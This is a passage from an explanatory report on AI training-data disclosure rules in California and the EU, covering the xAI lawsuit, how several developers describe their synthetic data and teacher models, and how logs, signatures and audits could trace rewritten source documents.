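### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary" covering twelve topics. According to the copy of the statute in AGORA, a database of AI laws, developers only have to state whether they used synthetic data. They may explain what the data was for, but they don't have to name a teacher model.

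Two other topics are more relevant to the publisher's problem. The developer must describe the sources or owners of the datasets "used in the development" of its system, and any cleaning, processing or other modification of them. Read literally, this covers an archive that a model rewrote, even if no original sentence survived. But a developer can answer in very general terms. The law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identified a specific dataset in its California disclosure. Both listed broad categories, including synthetic data.

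Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) lists "datasets generated using synthetic distilled data" among the company's proprietary datasets. That may be accurate, since Inflection commissioned or generated them, but the label can mislead because readers are unlikely to expect "proprietary" data to include another model's output.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 29 December 2025 to block the law, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* by CAIDP, a policy group that supports the law. xAI argues that the law forces it to speak, is too vague, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law, finding that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win (Insurance Journal, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published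 a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). The law remains in force but sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to use its general law against unfair competition.

xAI also told the court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. I think there is something to this, because a list that is specific enough for the publisher to find its newspaper is also specific enough for a competitor to copy. California's lawyers answer that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a secret it would have to reveal. That is a sensible defence, but the less the state demands, the less use the summaries are to a publisher.

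### What the companies have published

The European rules have made at least one company more open about its teacher models. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reproduces everything OpenAI's 2025 GPT-5 system card contained about training data. OpenAI listed public information, information from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers "provide or generate", but did not mention synthetic data. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had used GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 to generate training data.

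OpenAI introduces the three names with "including", so there may be others. It says it also used "specialized internal and third-party models" but doesn't name them. The owner of a teacher model would want to know whose the third-party models are. OpenAI doesn't mention seed documents in the summary.

Tracing GPT-6 Astra's synthetic data back a step leads to more synthetic data, with no indication of which documents any of it started from. In its summary for GPT-5.5, OpenAI again describes the training text as a mixture of public data, data from partnerships, synthetic data and text by people. GPT-5.6 came in at least three versions, Luna, Sol and Terra, and only Luna appears to have a summary.

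OpenAI's answers also depend on how it reads the questions. It ticked "No" when asked whether it had trained on users' interactions with the AI model, but under the next question, about its other products, it said it may train on interactions with ChatGPT and Codex. It gives March 2013 as the approximate start of its crawled data, more than two years before OpenAI was founded. In its California disclosure, according to Popular AI, it began collecting data around 2018. The earlier date may include pages that someone else had crawled, but outsiders have no way to resolve the discrepancy.

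Anthropic discloses less about its teacher models. Its system card for Claude Fable 5 mentions "synthetic data generated by other models", which could mean older versions of Claude, other companies' models or both. The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5*, an evaluation by researchers at Trinity College Dublin, notes that Anthropic's European summary for that model doesn't list the models that generated its synthetic data either. Outsiders therefore can't tell from Anthropic's documents which models' answers Claude was trained on, although Anthropic has accused several rivals of training on Claude's.

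The AI Accountability Lab also lists the European summaries it can find, in *GPAI Training Transparency*. At its latest count, it had found 80 and judged that another 46 models should have one but didn't. The list has summaries from two of the six Chinese companies that the American agencies accused of distillation, DeepSeek and MiniMax, but none from Moonshot, Alibaba, StepFun or Z.AI. It also includes a summary, not yet graded, for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, the model that Mustafa Suleyman said was free of distillation. A false statement on the European form can lead to a fine, so an answer there deserves somewhat more weight than a remark to the press.

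In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that no developer had listed the specific websites it crawled, although the form asks for them (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Most developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without stating which of its many versions they had used. If they had named the version, the publisher could have downloaded it and searched it for its articles. The lab also couldn't find any mention in the summaries of the data sources at issue in current AI lawsuits.

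*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) introduces the method that the lab uses to grade summaries for transparency and usefulness. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ and a D+, Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+, and DeepSeek-V4 two D+ grades. The grades reflect how fully a developer answered the form and whether a rightsholder could use the answers, but not whether the answers are true, so a detailed but false summary could score very well.

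Microsoft's Phi-4 received the lowest grades on the list, a D and an F, even though the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes the model's synthetic data at length. The data included about 50 types and totalled around 400 billion tokens. Microsoft made some of it from excerpts of web pages, books and code, known as seeds. The report reveals more about seeds than most companies do, but it mentions books only as a category, so an author still can't find out whether hers was used.

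### An open model for comparison

The two top grades, both A+, went to Baguettotron and Monad, very small models from the French company Pleias. Pleias trained both on SYNTH, a synthetic dataset it has published in full. Language models wrote the texts in SYNTH from more than 50,000 Wikipedia articles, and the dataset lists each text's seed beside it. If the publisher suspected Pleias, it could download SYNTH and search the seeds for its own articles, without querying the model or computing a p-value.

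This works because Pleias chose seeds that it was free to name. A developer that trains on a copied archive has good reason not to publish a list of its sources. Even Pleias's seeds don't account for all the data behind the texts, because the models that wrote them had been trained on other data before they were given any Wikipedia articles.

A company that is generally open may still not publish the documents that the law requires. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers score AI companies on 100 indicators, gave IBM 95 points in its 2025 edition. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024, and training data was among the subjects on which companies were most opaque. But the AI Accountability Lab could not find the summary that European law requires for any of four recent models in IBM's Granite series. A regulator who looked only at whether companies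 had published these summaries would think IBM was secretive. I suspect that IBM has just been slow with one form, which is a much smaller failing than hiding the data.

### When more came out later

Court cases and peer review sometimes reveal more than a company had published, which makes it possible to check the earlier statement.

In the Claude 3 model card, Anthropic described the training data as a mix of public information from the internet, data from third parties and contractors, and data it had generated itself. Authors then sued, and Ertan and colleagues note that *Bartz v. Anthropic* depended on the company's documents and admissions. According to the 2025 ruling, Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. The judge found that training on books was fair use but building a permanent library from pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later agreed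 to pay $1.5 billion.

The model card's phrase "publicly available information" wasn't exactly false, since anybody could download the pirated files. But no reader could have inferred that it included a pirate library. A perfect membership test wouldn't have revealed the piracy either. It could have shown that Claude had trained on a particular novel, but not whether Anthropic had bought the book, scanned a second-hand copy or downloaded it illegally, and the settlement was about the illegal downloads.

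DeepSeek's case is harder to judge. Reviewers of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, asked about distillation. According to the journal's news report, DeepSeek's researchers answered that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that R1's base model had trained on web pages, which by then included a good deal of AI-generated text.

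That answer was more informative than the original preprint, and it offers an innocent explanation for some of the resemblance that tests find between R1 and other models. But it's quite narrow, because as reported it leaves out other companies' models and ordinary final answers. OpenAI's reasoning would have been difficult to copy anyway, since OpenAI hid it from users. The American agencies accused DeepSeek of distillation a year later, but neither side has published any records. Reviewers can question an author, but they don't normally inspect the training files.

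### What only a record can show

If the publisher and a rival newspaper both reported on the same council meeting, a test on the finished model can't easily tell which report a developer rewrote to make training data. A developer that logged its rewriting could look up the rewritten text and find the report it came from. Identifying the source is the main advantage of records over tests, and for a pretrained model, records may be the only way to do it.

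A developer can leave something out of its disclosure, and readers can't tell from the document that it is missing. It can also use wording broad enough to cover anything. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, for example, describes its private third-party datasets as "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts". The developer may also not know everything that is in its training data.

Many developers probably don't know the source or licence terms of their training data. In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Shayne Longpre and colleagues audited more than 1,800 text datasets used to train language models, tracing each one to its creators and comparing the original licence with the one shown on popular hosting sites. More than 70% of the licences were missing from those sites, and more than half of the ones given were wrong. This can happen when a researcher releases a dataset for non-commercial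 use, somebody else merges it with ten others, and a third person uploads the bundle with one licence for everything, or none.

Synthetic data makes the problem worse, because records of its seeds and teacher model can be lost as well as its licence. A developer that buys such a dataset from an intermediary could complete the European form in good faith and still disclose nothing useful. The Commission asks about a teacher's training data only "if known", so a developer that doesn't ask its supplier has less to disclose than one that does.

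### Logs, signatures and audits

Keeping a record of seed documents would take little storage. For each text it generates, a developer could store the model's name and separate digital fingerprints of the seed document, the instruction and the output. At about 100 bytes a record, a billion synthetic texts would need 100 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. If a publisher supplied fingerprints of its articles, the developer or an auditor could then look for matches without either side showing the other its data. But changing one comma changes a fingerprint completely, so the two sides would have to agree on a standard way to clean up the text, or compare short passages instead of whole articles.

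Signatures help when data passes from one owner to another. A dataset's creator can sign a record of its seeds, licence and teacher with a private key, and each later owner can add a signed entry. The record travels with the data, and anyone can check that nobody has altered it. But a signature proves only who made a statement and that it hasn't changed since, so a false first entry would still pass the check for every later owner.

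An auditor with access to the developer's files could check the entries by drawing synthetic texts at random and looking for signs that the recorded seed isn't the real one. If 1% of the records were false and the auditor could recognise a false one, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But if only the publisher's 200,000 articles were hidden among a billion synthetic texts, 0.02% of the records would be false, and the same sample would catch one about 6% of the time. The auditor would need around 15,000 texts for a 95% chance. Random checks work best against carelessness, so a publisher with a specific suspicion should ask for a targeted search.

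If the developer ran the rewriting model itself and recorded the random seed, an auditor could rerun the model with that seed and check whether it produces the same text. When a commercial provider did the rewriting, the provider's query log is an independent record of the same facts, if it still exists.

A dishonest developer could also leave the rewritten archive out of the records. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a partial solution. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and gives them to a verifier, along with the data in the order it was used. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, so the verifier can check each copy against the data that supposedly came right before it. These are the best conditions for membership inference, because the model has had little time to forget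 the text. The method works well for catching data that the developer listed but didn't use. It is much harder to catch a small amount of unlisted data, such as the publisher's 200 million tokens in a corpus of 10 trillion.

No law described here requires developers to keep a public generation log. The AI Act does require most developers to keep confidential technical documentation that covers the type and provenance of their training data, and the AI Office can request it. A record of seeds would naturally belong in that documentation. The publisher would never see it, but a regulator could check the public summary against it.

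For now, a lawsuit is probably the publisher's best way to get access to the developer's files, and a vague entry in a European summary could help justify a search.
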